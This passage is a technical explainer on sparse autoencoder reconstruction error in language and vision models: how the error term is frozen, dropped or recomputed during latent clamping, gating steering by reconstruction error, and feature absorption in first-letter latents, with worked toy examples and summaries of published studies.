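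The researchers call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. In the middle layers, wider dictionaries with the same number of active latents had less linear error, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. This fits the proposal, since a wider dictionary has room for more of the missing concepts. It may also explain why large dictionaries reconstruct the same tokens poorly as small ones do. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's error well. If the dense and introduced parts already make up most of the error at 16,000 latents, adding more latents will reduce the error on each token only slightly, so tokens with high error will still have high error.

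To test whether the linear and nonlinear errors differ in kind, the researchers trained a new SAE on each, starting from a Gemma SAE whose error split about evenly between them. The SAE trained on the linear error left about 54% of its variance unexplained, against 59% for the nonlinear error. The linear-error SAE's latents also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability, measured by how well a language model could use a latent's description to predict when it would be active. These differences are small but in the expected direction. The nonlinear error evidently contains some learnable structure too. It also raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to its size.

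Another result casts some doubt on the researchers' suspicion that the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error. When they replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best activations, keeping the same decoder directions, total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. So if the SAE does introduce this error, a poor choice of activations is probably not the main reason. The decoder directions could be wrong, or more of the nonlinear error could belong to the dense part than the researchers thought.

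### Dictionaries trained on the error

If missing concepts make up much of the error, a second dictionary trained on the error should find them. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, 2025) tried this with SAEs trained on general, mostly English web text. They kept the original SAE fixed and trained a small one, with 1,024 latents, to predict its error on a specialised kind of text. The new reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs.

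| Text (Qwen-2.5-7B) | Unexplained before | Unexplained after | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 54.5% | 27.5% | 50% |
| Chemistry | 42.9% | 28.4% | 34% |
| UN debates | 30.7% | 22.6% | 26% |

The small SAE used only about five active latents per token. When reconstructions replaced the model's activations on Russian text, adding the small SAE reduced prediction loss from 4.72 to 2.06, so the part of the error it captured was important to the model's predictions. On general text, adding it had almost no effect. Its latents resembled the original SAE's latents less than those added by other methods of extending the dictionary did, which suggests that many represent concepts the original SAE had missed.

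*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports similar evidence from applying the analysis of Engels and colleagues to Gemma 2 9B on clinical text. SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and less of that error was linearly predictable.

Theory gives a reason to expect SAEs to do worse on unfamiliar text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the latents of an optimal dictionary must satisfy, and uses them to explain which features an SAE can leave in its error. Real SAEs met these conditions on their training data, but violated them more as the test data became less similar to it.

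A researcher who picks a latent from its top English examples and then clamps it on Russian or chemistry prompts may therefore be using an SAE that misses about half of what is in the activations. The latent is likely to account for less of the concept on these prompts than on the English examples.

### What a clamp leaves in the error

As with shrinkage, if the experimenter adds the old error back when ablating a latent, any part of the concept that is in the error remains. The model might then still mention the concept, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the latent doesn't contribute to those mentions.

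If the text had really lacked the concept, the error would almost certainly have been different as well. This follows from the definition, because the error is a function of the activation. Say the activation changes by $\delta$ and the set $A$ of active latents stays the same. With a ReLU, Top-k or JumpReLU encoder, the error then changes by

$$\Delta e = \delta - \sum_{j \in A} (w_j \cdot \delta)\, d_j .$$

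This is zero only if the active latents reconstruct $\delta$ exactly. So a clamp that keeps the old error combines an edited latent with the error from the unedited text.

We can't tell from the regressions of Engels and colleagues how much this matters for a particular concept, because their $R^2$ describes differences between tokens that vary in thousands of ways at once. An $R^2$ of 50% doesn't mean that half of every concept's effect on the error is predictable, let alone that half of every concept is in the error. Some of the predictable error may come from directions the SAE never reconstructs, and concepts that depend on those directions would have no clear latent to clamp. Researchers clamp latents for concepts the SAE did find, so less of each of these concepts may be in the error than the averages suggest.

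A better test would compare two texts that differ only in the concept. The experimenter would subtract one text's reconstruction error from the other's and check whether adding the difference to the activation changes the model's behaviour as the concept does. This test is needed even when the reconstruction is good. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data with known true directions. Two types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary.

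### Large errors as a reason not to steer

An SAE's error on a given input is easy to compute, so it could serve as a warning. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, used it this way with CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies images by comparing them with text labels. Their method amplifies all of an image's active latents together, instead of clamping one. Before a final rescaling to the original length, the edited activation is

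$$x' = x + \alpha\,(x - b) - \alpha\, e(x),$$

where $b$ is roughly the average activation and $\alpha$ is the strength of the steering. The middle term exaggerates whatever distinguishes the image from the average. The last term is the unwanted part, and it grows with the error.

The researchers trained one SAE on three image collections. Steering with it raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on CIFAR-100, where the FVU was about 0.21, and by 3.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet, where it was about 0.44. On bird photographs, accuracy fell by 3 points and the FVU was about 1.93, a larger error than always returning the average would give.

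They then added a gate that skips steering for any image whose FVU is above a threshold. To set the threshold without labels, they chose the value that 99% of the training images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet stay below. These are the results on six collections that the SAE had not seen in training:

| Images | Accuracy without steering | Steering every image | With the gate | Images steered with the gate |
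|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0.1% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 51.8% | 45.8% | 51.9% | 7% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 31.6% | 30.8% | 31.6% | 86% |
| Food | 80.7% | 81.1% | 80.7% | 1% |
| Flowers | 63.7% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 23% |
| Objects (Caltech101) | 78.5% | 79.7% | 78.8% | 24% |

The gate prevented the large losses on aircraft and scenes, mostly by turning steering off for nearly every image in those collections. It also removed most of the gain on objects. With a stricter threshold, it steered 54% of the satellite images, and accuracy fell to 30.4%, lower than with steering every image. Reconstruction error was thus a good sign that an SAE did not suit a kind of image, but a weaker guide to which individual images to steer.

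The formula behind this gate does not apply to clamping a single latent with the error kept, because the error cancels out of that edit. A large error could still indicate that the latent captures only part of the concept on that token. One could test this in language models by checking whether clamps fail more often on tokens with large errors.

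## Freezing, dropping or recomputing the error term

The error cancels out of a clamp only if the experimenter adds it back unchanged, as Anthropic did with the bridge latent. An experimenter can also leave it out, or recompute it after the clamp has changed the activation. Even with the same latent and target value, these three treatments can pass quite different vectors to the later layers.

### One clamp with three results

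Suppose the activation is $x = (2, 1, 0.5)$ and the SAE has two latents and no bias. The first latent has direction $(1, 0, 0)$, but its encoder picks up only 0.9 of the first coordinate, so its activation is 1.8. The second has direction $(0, 1, 0)$ and the correct activation of 1. Neither covers the third coordinate. The reconstruction is therefore $(1.8, 1, 0)$ and the error is $(0.2, 0, 0.5)$. If the first coordinate is the concept we want to change, the error contains a little of that concept (0.2) and something unrelated (0.5).

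Clamping the first latent to 0 turns the reconstruction into $(0, 1, 0)$. With a frozen error, the model receives $(0.2, 1, 0.5)$, which preserves the third coordinate but also leaves a tenth of the concept. With a dropped error, the model receives $(0, 1, 0)$, which removes both the concept and the third coordinate.

To recompute the error, we run the SAE on the frozen result, $(0.2, 1, 0.5)$. The first latent's activation is now 0.18, which makes the new error $(0.02, 0, 0.5)$. Clamping the latent to 0 again and adding this error gives $(0.02, 1, 0.5)$. Each further round divides the first coordinate by ten, so the result approaches $(0, 1, 0.5)$.

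If we clamp the latent to 10 instead, freezing the error term gives a first coordinate of 10.2, and the encoder returns only 9.18 for that vector. Recomputing it once raises the first coordinate to 11.02. Further recomputation converges to $10/0.9 \approx 11.11$, where the encoder returns exactly 10.

| Error term | Result of clamping to 0 | Encoder then returns | Result of clamping to 10 | Encoder then returns |
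|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | (0.2, 1, 0.5) | 0.18 | (10.2, 1, 0.5) | 9.18 |
| Dropped | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | (10, 1, 0) | 9 |
| Recomputed until stable | (0, 1, 0.5) | 0 | (11.11, 1, 0.5) | 10 |

We have to compute the new error from the edited activation. If we instead subtract the edited reconstruction $(0, 1, 0)$ from the original activation, we get $(2, 0, 0.5)$. Adding this error back to the edited reconstruction restores the original $(2, 1, 0.5)$, so the clamp has no effect.

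### When recomputing settles

Each round of recomputing repeats the frozen clamp on the latest activation:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \big(c - f_i(x_n)\big)\, d_i .$$

While the latent is active, each round multiplies the gap between its activation and the target $c$ by $1 - w_i \cdot d_i$. The gap shrinks if $w_i \cdot d_i$ lies between 0 and 2. In the example it is 0.9, so the gap falls to a tenth each time. For a ReLU encoder and a positive target, the process ends at

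$$x_\infty = x + \frac{c - (w_i \cdot x + b_i)}{w_i \cdot d_i}\; d_i .$$

If the latent was already active, the numerator is $c - f_i(x)$, the same change that an ordinary clamp makes with the error frozen. Recomputing the error then moves the activation in the same direction as freezing it and changes only the distance. An experimenter who tries several clamp strengths with a frozen error will therefore test many of the same edits.

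Freezing and recomputing differ more where the latent is inactive, because recomputing also compensates for a negative linear output $w_i \cdot x + b_i$, which freezing ignores. The formula printed in *AxBench* has the same numerator, so it reaches the consistent state in a single step if $w_i \cdot d_i$ is close to 1.

Some targets have no consistent state. A ReLU encoder never returns a negative number, so a negative target pushes the activation further in every round. In the example, clamping to −5 takes the first coordinate to −4.8, then −9.8, then −14.8. A JumpReLU encoder never returns a value between zero and its threshold, so targets in that range have no consistent state either. A Top-k encoder can also set the latent to zero because other latents have become larger.

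When the experimenter clamps several latents at once, or tries to hold the other latents at their old values, overlapping directions make each push change the other readings. Suppose three latents start at 0 and we want all three at 10. Their encoder vectors equal their decoder directions, all of length 1, and each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.6. The first round adds 10 along each direction, which brings every latent to $10 + 6 + 6 = 22$. The correction subtracts 12 along each direction and takes them to −4.4, which the encoder outputs as 0. The next three rounds bring them all to 17.6, then 0.9, then 20.9, and the process never settles.

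For a set of active latents, the gaps are guaranteed to shrink only if every eigenvalue of $I - M$ has an absolute value below 1, where $M_{ij} = w_i \cdot d_j$. For the three latents in this example, one eigenvalue is −1.2, so the condition fails. Correcting only part of each gap per round would solve the problem here, as would solving the linear equations for the pushes directly.

### Keeping the old error

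If the target equals the latent's current activation, a frozen clamp changes nothing. Any change in the model's behaviour must therefore come from the push along $d_i$, which is the main reason to freeze the error. Freezing the error also makes the edit easy to analyse. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) keeps the error in all its interventions, so the effect of a small edit is approximately the edit multiplied by the model's sensitivity in that direction. This approximation holds even for a JumpReLU encoder, whose output jumps at the threshold.

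But the error from before the clamp may not fit the clamped activation. In the example, text that naturally gave the first latent an activation of 10 would have an error of 1.11 on the first axis, while the frozen clamp uses 0.2. The errors of real SAEs also change with the activation, so they can have the same mismatch.

Recomputing fixes this mismatch only along the clamped direction. Suppose the third coordinate usually rises with the concept. Activations on real text about the concept would then have a third coordinate above 0.5, but recomputing leaves it at 0.5, as freezing does. The resulting activation can therefore be consistent with the encoder but unlike any the model produces without intervention.

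It is hard to predict how much of a concept will survive in a frozen error. In *Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic study of how models compute their answers, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) often had to clamp features to negative multiples of their original values to change an output noticeably. They suspect that their interventions capture the model's mechanisms only incompletely. With a frozen error, the toy clamp also needs a negative target, −0.2, to bring the first coordinate to 0.

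One of their prompts was the beginning of an acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Reversing the sign of a feature that promotes "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect, but setting it to −5 times its original value had a clear effect. The error could explain why such a large change was needed, but so could the feature's indirect effects on the answer through other features.

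Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, obtained more encouraging results with Pythia-70M, a very small open model. They trained SAEs on every layer's attention output, feed-forward (MLP) output and residual stream. They then tested whether the model picks the right verb form, as in "The secretaries near the cars *have*". Ablating only a few latents removed this ability even when they left all the errors in place, so the errors alone could not sustain the behaviour.

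In their second, harder experiment, they trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. On balanced data, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9%. The researchers then examined 67 latents that contributed to the classifier's answers and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession, many of them related to gender. Agreement with gender fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and accuracy on the profession rose to 88.5%.

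They then retrained the classifier on the original one-sided data, in which gender predicted every label perfectly. If the errors had still contained an easily usable gender signal, the classifier could have learned to rely on it. Instead, its agreement with gender fell further, to 52.0%. So the ablation apparently left little of this concept behind, at least in a form that a linear classifier readily picks up. But the SAEs in this study missed only 1 to 15% of the variance, and the result may not hold for SAEs that miss half of it.

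In the worst case, there are hardly any latents to clamp. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, and the model refused. On the scrambled words, almost everything their method picked up was error, and they could not trace where the features behind the refusal got their input.

### Leaving the error out

Dropping the error term tests whether the dictionary is sufficient for a task. If the model still performs the task using reconstructions alone, the latents contain the necessary information, and no error term remains to compensate for what the experimenter ablates.

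Many SAEs do badly when their error term is dropped. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream errors from their circuits severely disrupted the model and limited how much of its performance any circuit could recover. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm, probably because each of these outputs is only one contribution to the residual stream, which carries everything from the earlier layers.

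Ameisen and colleagues dropped the errors throughout a model. They used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, and the features of a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. When they replaced every MLP in an 18-layer research model with these features, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They chose prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text.

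Engels and colleagues found no part of the error that could be dropped without harm. When they added back either the linearly predictable part or the rest, the model's prediction quality recovered roughly in proportion to the size of the part they added.

A clamp with a dropped error therefore makes two changes at once:

$$x' - x = \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i \;-\; e(x) .$$

To isolate the clamp's effect, the experimenter has to compare the clamped run with a run on the unclamped reconstruction, not with the untouched model. In the toy case, this means comparing $(0, 1, 0)$ with $(1.8, 1, 0)$. Even then, both runs use damaged activations, and the same change might affect the intact model differently.

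### One edited layer or several

When only one layer is edited, the experimenter can calculate the frozen error as the model runs, without storing anything from a separate run. A clamp in layer 15 does not change the activation that reaches that layer, because that activation depends on the tokens so far and the earlier layers.

However, the clamp changes the text that the model writes, and the errors on later tokens come from that text. Once a clamped model has begun to write about a bridge, the frozen error comes from text about a bridge, so it should fit the clamped value better than the error on the user's question does, since the question may have nothing to do with bridges.

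An edit in layer 10 does change what reaches an SAE in layer 15. The experimenter must then choose between a fresh error, calculated from the activation that arrives, and a clean error, stored from a run without any edits on the same tokens. Call the arriving activation $x$ and the unedited one $x^0$. If nobody clamps anything in layer 15, a fresh error reproduces $x$ exactly. A stored error gives

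$$\hat{x}(x) + e(x^0) = x - \big[e(x) - e(x^0)\big],$$

which removes whatever part of the earlier edit's effect the second SAE fails to reconstruct.

Suppose an earlier clamp has raised the toy activation from $(2, 1, 0.5)$ to $(3, 1, 0.8)$. With a fresh error, the model receives the whole change. With the stored error, it receives $(2.7, 1, 0) + (0.2, 0, 0.5) = (2.9, 1, 0.5)$, which keeps most of the change on the first axis and loses the change on the third. A stored error is therefore useful for testing whether one latent affects the output *through other latents*, and a fresh error is useful for measuring the earlier clamp's overall effect on the model.

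Marks and colleagues compute a fresh error at each SAE. They split the incoming activation into the latents' reconstruction and an error, then add the two back together, which leaves the activation unchanged. They treat each latent and each error as a node in a graph of the model's computation, and use gradients to estimate how much the output depends on each node. They hold the error constant when calculating a latent's gradient, because otherwise the error would cancel any change the latent made to the reconstruction, and every latent would seem to have no effect. The result estimates the effect of clamping the latent with a frozen error.

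Their graphs can still show an earlier latent influencing a later error. Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back as constants and calculate no inputs for them, so their graphs omit any effect that a feature has by changing a later error. In one example, the model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". About 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest to error nodes.

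Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a method they call constrained patching to intervene on the real model. They calculate the edited MLP outputs for a range of layers once, hold them at those values, and let the model run normally from the end of the range. Inside the range, the errors keep their original values and nothing responds to the edit. Adding a feature's direction in every layer without holding the outputs fixed could count its effect twice, because the addition in one layer may already cause part of the change added in the next.

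They also describe iterative patching, which recalculates the features in the range after each edit. This includes the edit's knock-on effects, but it can cause cascading errors because it repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations. The toy case doesn't have this problem because its only inaccuracy is a constant factor. With a real SAE or transcoder, each pass can also introduce new errors.

Ameisen and colleagues ran a check that gives a rough idea of how much inaccuracy constant errors introduce. They made the same small changes in the real model and in the version built from features and constant errors, with fixed attention patterns in both, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Constant errors can't account for all of the differences,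 though. The feature version also keeps fixed the factors by which the real model rescales its activations, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is why the sizes of the effects diverged so much.

### Software and recent papers

Software can make this choice without the user noticing. SAELens, an open library for training and running SAEs, has an option called `use_error_term`, which its *Usage Guide* describes. With the option on, the output is the reconstruction plus the error, so an SAE with no edits leaves the model's activations unchanged. Users can then also set the error to zero. The guide's ablation examples do not turn the option on. One ablates a single latent while the model runs on the reconstruction. Another, written for a different library, ablates the ten most active latents on every token and overwrites the model's activations with the decoded result. Anyone who copies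 either example drops the error, and may mistake the damage from poor reconstruction for an effect of the ablated latents.

*circuit-tracer*, an open library based on Anthropic's method, calculates the direct effects of both features and error nodes. It also lets users set features to any value.

Several papers from late 2026 freeze the error. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, explain why they do so. They study models that process an image as a grid of patches, with one vector for each patch. To find out what a latent stands for, they multiply its activation by a factor $\gamma$ and convert the edited patch vectors back into a picture. Decoding the edited latents directly would be the obvious method, but then the SAE's reconstruction errors would mix with the intended change. They therefore keep the original vector $h$ and add only the change that the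 edit causes:

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k\, w_k ,$$

where $z_k$ is the latent's activation and $w_k$ is here its decoder direction. At $\gamma = 1$ this returns the original vector, and a negative $\gamma$ takes the latent below zero. Because the method multiplies the activation, it does nothing on patches where the latent is silent, whereas clamping to a positive value would add the concept there too. Gu and colleagues also limit the edit to the patches that account for at least 80% of the latent's total activation, with a minimum of four.

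To test whether the edited pictures help, they gave GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI, examples of images with high and low activations and asked it which of two similar images activated a latent more strongly. Adding the edited pictures raised its accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of eight combinations of dataset and image model, and lowered it by 0.7 points in the other. The edited pictures thus added a little information about what a latent represents, but the test did not compare ways of handling the error term.

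A frozen error still depends on how the SAE divides an activation between its latents and the error. In the toy case, we could ignore the encoder and choose the non-negative activations that best reconstruct $x$. The first latent would then be 2 instead of 1.8, the error would be $(0, 0, 0.5)$, and a frozen clamp to 0 would give $(0, 1, 0.5)$. This is the same result as recomputing the error repeatedly, but it takes only one step.

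In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this kind of substitution in Gemma and Llama models. They used pairs of sentences, one calling for "is" and the other for "are". For a fixed group of latents, they replaced the activations from one sentence with those from the other and left everything else unchanged, including the error term. They did this once with the encoder's activations and once with refitted ones, which used the same active latents and reconstructed the sentences at least as well.

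On 304 new inputs for Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's version of the edit made the model prefer the other verb in 175 cases. When Zhang and colleagues scaled the refitted edit to the same total length, it failed in 11 of those cases and succeeded in one other. The effects of the two versions differed by an average of 0.181 logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. When they scaled the refitted edit to shift the model's next-token predictions by the same overall amount, the average difference fell to 0.021 and the two versions had the same outcome in every case. They treat this second method only as a diagnostic because it sets the edit's strength using the outputs being compared. The result still suggests that most of the remaining difference on these inputs came from the strength of the edits.

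No published study appears to have compared a model's behavior under the same clamps with the error frozen, dropped and recomputed. Such a study would have to control for the strength of the edit. When $w_i \cdot d_i$ is below 1, recomputing pushes an active latent further than freezing does, so it could seem to work better only because the edit is larger. Dropping the error would need a separate control, such as the unclamped reconstruction, because changing the strength doesn't restore the missing error.

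## The "starts with S" latent that stays silent on "short"

Even an SAE with no reconstruction error can divide an activation among its latents so that a clamp misses its concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this problem while looking for latents that detect the first letter of a word, and named it feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

### A task with known answers

For most concepts, nobody has a complete list of the inputs that should activate a latent. Spelling is an exception, because anyone can check whether a word begins with S. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word, such as "dog", after a few solved examples ("tartan" has the first letter T, "mirth" has the first letter M). They studied the activation at the token of the word being asked about.

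For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The learned weights form a vector, so the probe for S gives a direction for "starts with S" that doesn't depend on any SAE. They then searched each of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs for the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe's direction. Usually one latent stood out, or at most a few.

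They scored probes and latents by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how often the word begins with the letter when the latent is active) and recall (what share of the words beginning with that letter activate the latent). No SAE matched the probes' F1 scores. First-letter latents tended to have high precision but low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and low precision but high recall in SAEs with many.

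### Latents 6510 and 1085

The paper's main case comes from an SAE on the residual stream after layer 3. Neuronpedia lists it as a JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 latents and an average of 59 active per token. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S. It has an F1 of 0.81 and activates on "snake", "soggy", "steam", "soccer" and "sax". It does not activate on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it.

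Latent 1085 is active on "short" instead. It responds to variants of this one word, such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, compared with 0.52 for latent 6510. This is still well above the similarity of two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space, which is typically about 0.02.

Latent 1085 is only weakly aligned with the probe, but it activates strongly. On "short" it is about five times as active as latent 6510 is on other S words. If both decoder directions have length 1, latent 1085 adds about $5 \times 0.12 = 0.6$ along the probe's direction, where latent 6510 would normally add $1 \times 0.52 = 0.52$. The reconstruction therefore contains about the usual amount of "starts with S", but it comes from a latent whose natural label is "short".

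To find out whether the model uses this part, Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents one at a time on "short", keeping the error term. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, which cuts the odds of S against a typical other letter by a factor of about 400. Ablating any other latent changed the difference by less than 0.5.

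This alone doesn't prove that the S direction matters. Latent 1085 also carries whatever else the model knows about "short", and a model that no longer knows which word it is looking at can't spell it. So the researchers repeated the ablation after projecting the probe's direction out of the latent's decoder direction. With $p$ for the probe's direction at length 1, the vector they removed was a multiple of

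$$d_\perp = d - (d \cdot p)\, p .$$

This ablation removes $d_\perp$ from latent 1085's contribution and leaves the S part, which lies along the probe's direction. Since $d \cdot p$ is only 0.12, $d_\perp$ has 99% of the length of $d$. Yet removing it no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

This pattern differs from ordinary feature splitting. A layer 0 SAE for the same model has one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". An experimenter could guess that division and clamp both latents. Nothing about the meaning or spelling of "short" suggests it would be an exception among S words.

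### Why training favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues suspected that the sparsity penalty causes absorption, and tested this on artificial data. They built activations from four concepts with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, and trained an SAE with four latents on them. The first concept appeared in 25% of the activations and each of the others in 5%. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned exactly one latent for each.

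They then changed one thing. The second concept still occurred in 5% of the activations, but now only together with the first, just as "short" only occurs where "starts with S" is true. *Toy models of feature absorption in SAEs*, a blog post about these experiments, gives sample activations:

| Concepts present | Latent for the first concept | Latent for the second concept |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.99 | 0 |
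| First and second | 0 | 1.42 |

When both concepts are present, the general latent doesn't activate, and the specific latent reconstructs both concepts by itself. It can do this because its decoder direction, which has length 1, has turned to point between the two concepts, and its activation of 1.42 is close to $\sqrt{2}$, the length of the vector $(1, 1)$. Neither a shortage of latents nor superposition can be the reason, because the SAE had one latent for each concept and the concepts' directions were perpendicular.

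The outcome was less extreme when the strength of the first concept varied. A single latent can only add the two concepts in a fixed proportion, so the SAE used the general latent for small corrections. With both concepts at full strength, the general latent's activation was 0.20 instead of the usual value of about 1, and it fell silent when the first concept weakened to 0.75. The researchers call this partial absorption. In another variant, the second concept appeared without the first in 5% of its occurrences. Absorption was slight under a weak sparsity penalty, but under one four times as strong, the general latent again stayed silent whenever both concepts were present.

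A short proof in the paper shows what the SAE gains. Let $g$ be the direction of the general concept and $s$ that of the specific one, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption in an SAE with two latents and no biases:

$$w_1 = g - \delta s, \quad d_1 = g, \qquad\quad w_2 = s, \quad d_2 = s + \delta g .$$

At $\delta = 0$, each latent matches one concept. As $\delta$ grows, the specific latent's decoder direction includes more of the general concept, and the general latent's encoder responds less when the specific concept is present.

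If only the general concept is present, the input is $g$, the activations are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is $g$. If both are present, the input is $g + s$ and the activations are $1 - \delta$ and 1. The reconstruction is then

$$(1 - \delta)\, g + (s + \delta g) = g + s .$$

So the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The sum of the activations, however, falls from 2 to 1 on inputs with both concepts. If such inputs have probability $p_{\text{both}}$ and inputs with only the general concept have probability $p_{\text{gen}}$, the expected sparsity penalty is proportional to

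$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{gen}} .$$

With the frequencies of the toy model, 5% and 20%, full absorption lowers this from 0.30 to 0.25 at no cost in reconstruction.

The penalty in the proof doesn't depend on the length of the decoder directions, and $d_2$ gets longer as $\delta$ grows. The penalty that Anthropic used for Claude multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction. On inputs with both concepts, this penalty would be $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Absorption would still reduce the penalty, but by less than in the proof.

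Absorption also helps SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising the size of their activations. The blog post *Looking for feature absorption automatically* gives the example "Sam is short". With one latent per concept, "Sam" activates the S latent and "short" activates two latents, which makes three. With absorption the total is two, because the S latent stays silent on "short". A Top-k SAE can then use the free slot to represent something else. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a Batch Top-k SAE on artificial data.

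The proof compares only the SAEs in this family, so it does not establish that the best SAE overall would absorb, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out. But *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also derives absorption from hierarchies of concepts and connects it with partial minima of the training objective, where training can get stuck. Such hierarchies also exist outside spelling, since every dog is an animal and every 3 is a number. However, Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in real language models only for first letters.

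### Measuring the absorption rate

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues define a rate for each letter. They first choose the main latents for the letter, usually one. They add another only if it raises the F1 of a classifier built on these latents by more than 0.03, so that splits like the one between "l" and "L" don't count as absorption. Next they collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main latents, and take a random 200 if there are more. For each word, they estimate the effect of ablating every latent.

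A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the most damaging ablation meets two conditions. Its cosine similarity with the probe must be above 0.025, and its effect on the logit difference must be at least 1.0 larger than that of the runner-up. The rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words with the letter that the probe detects}} .$$

The researchers set the thresholds by inspecting examples. The similarity threshold does little by itself, because more than a tenth of random directions would pass it. The researchers describe it mainly as a way to avoid needless ablations with little compute. The required lead of 1.0 is stricter. They expect any value between 0.5 and 3.0 to work as well, and for "short" the lead was more than 5.

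Averaged over letters, the absorption rate reached about 0.35 in some SAEs. It was higher in dictionaries with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher when fewer latents were active per token. It showed no clear trend across layers. Absorption also appeared in SAEs trained for the study on two other small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

Engels and colleagues found that wider dictionaries leave less linearly predictable error. A wider dictionary may therefore leave less of a concept in the error term but absorb more of it into specific latents, which would still make the concept hard to clamp cleanly.

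The measurements stop at layer 17 of Gemma's 26 because, around layer 18, attention copies the letter from the word's own token to the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. After that point, ablating a latent at the word's token has almost no effect, whether or not absorption has occurred. The researchers think absorption continues in later layers, but this method can't detect it there.

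In the layers it does cover, the rate is probably an underestimate. It leaves out words on which the main latent is weakly active, and words on which several latents share the general concept. *SAEBench* (2025) later adapted the metric to include both. On the other hand, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the original paper gives no estimate of false positives. (Not every paper means the same thing by the term. In *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), absorption is the collapse of a general concept and its specific cases into one shared direction.)

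### Clamping an absorbed concept

The consequences for clamping follow from the same arithmetic as the proof. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured from Gemma. The first coordinate represents "starts with S", and the second represents everything particular to the word "short", so the activation for "short" is $(1, 1)$. If we ignore what is particular to "snake" and "dog", their activations are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$.

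The SAE has fully absorbed the concept. Its general latent has decoder direction $(1, 0)$ and encoder vector $(1, -1)$, so it is active on "snake" but not on "short". Its specific latent has decoder direction $(1, 1)$ and encoder vector $(0, 1)$, so it is active only on "short".

| Clamp | "short" (1, 1) becomes | "snake" (1, 0) becomes | "dog" (0, 0) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General latent to 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
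| General latent to 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| General latent to −1 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Specific latent to 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

Suppose an experimenter wants to remove "starts with S" from "short" and leave the rest of the word alone, which would give $(0, 1)$. Clamping the general latent to 0 has no effect because that latent is already at 0. Clamping the specific latent to 0 removes "starts with S", but it also removes everything else about the word.

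One clamp in the table, setting the general latent to −1, gives the right result for "short", but it also pushes "snake" and "dog" to −1 on the first coordinate. For "snake", the right value would have been 0. No single setting of the general latent removes the concept from all S words, because the right value depends on whether another latent has already supplied the concept.

Clamping the general latent to 1 has the opposite fault. It leaves "short" with twice the normal amount of "starts with S", although an experimenter might expect every word to end up with the same amount. "Dog" gains the normal amount, and "snake" keeps what it had.

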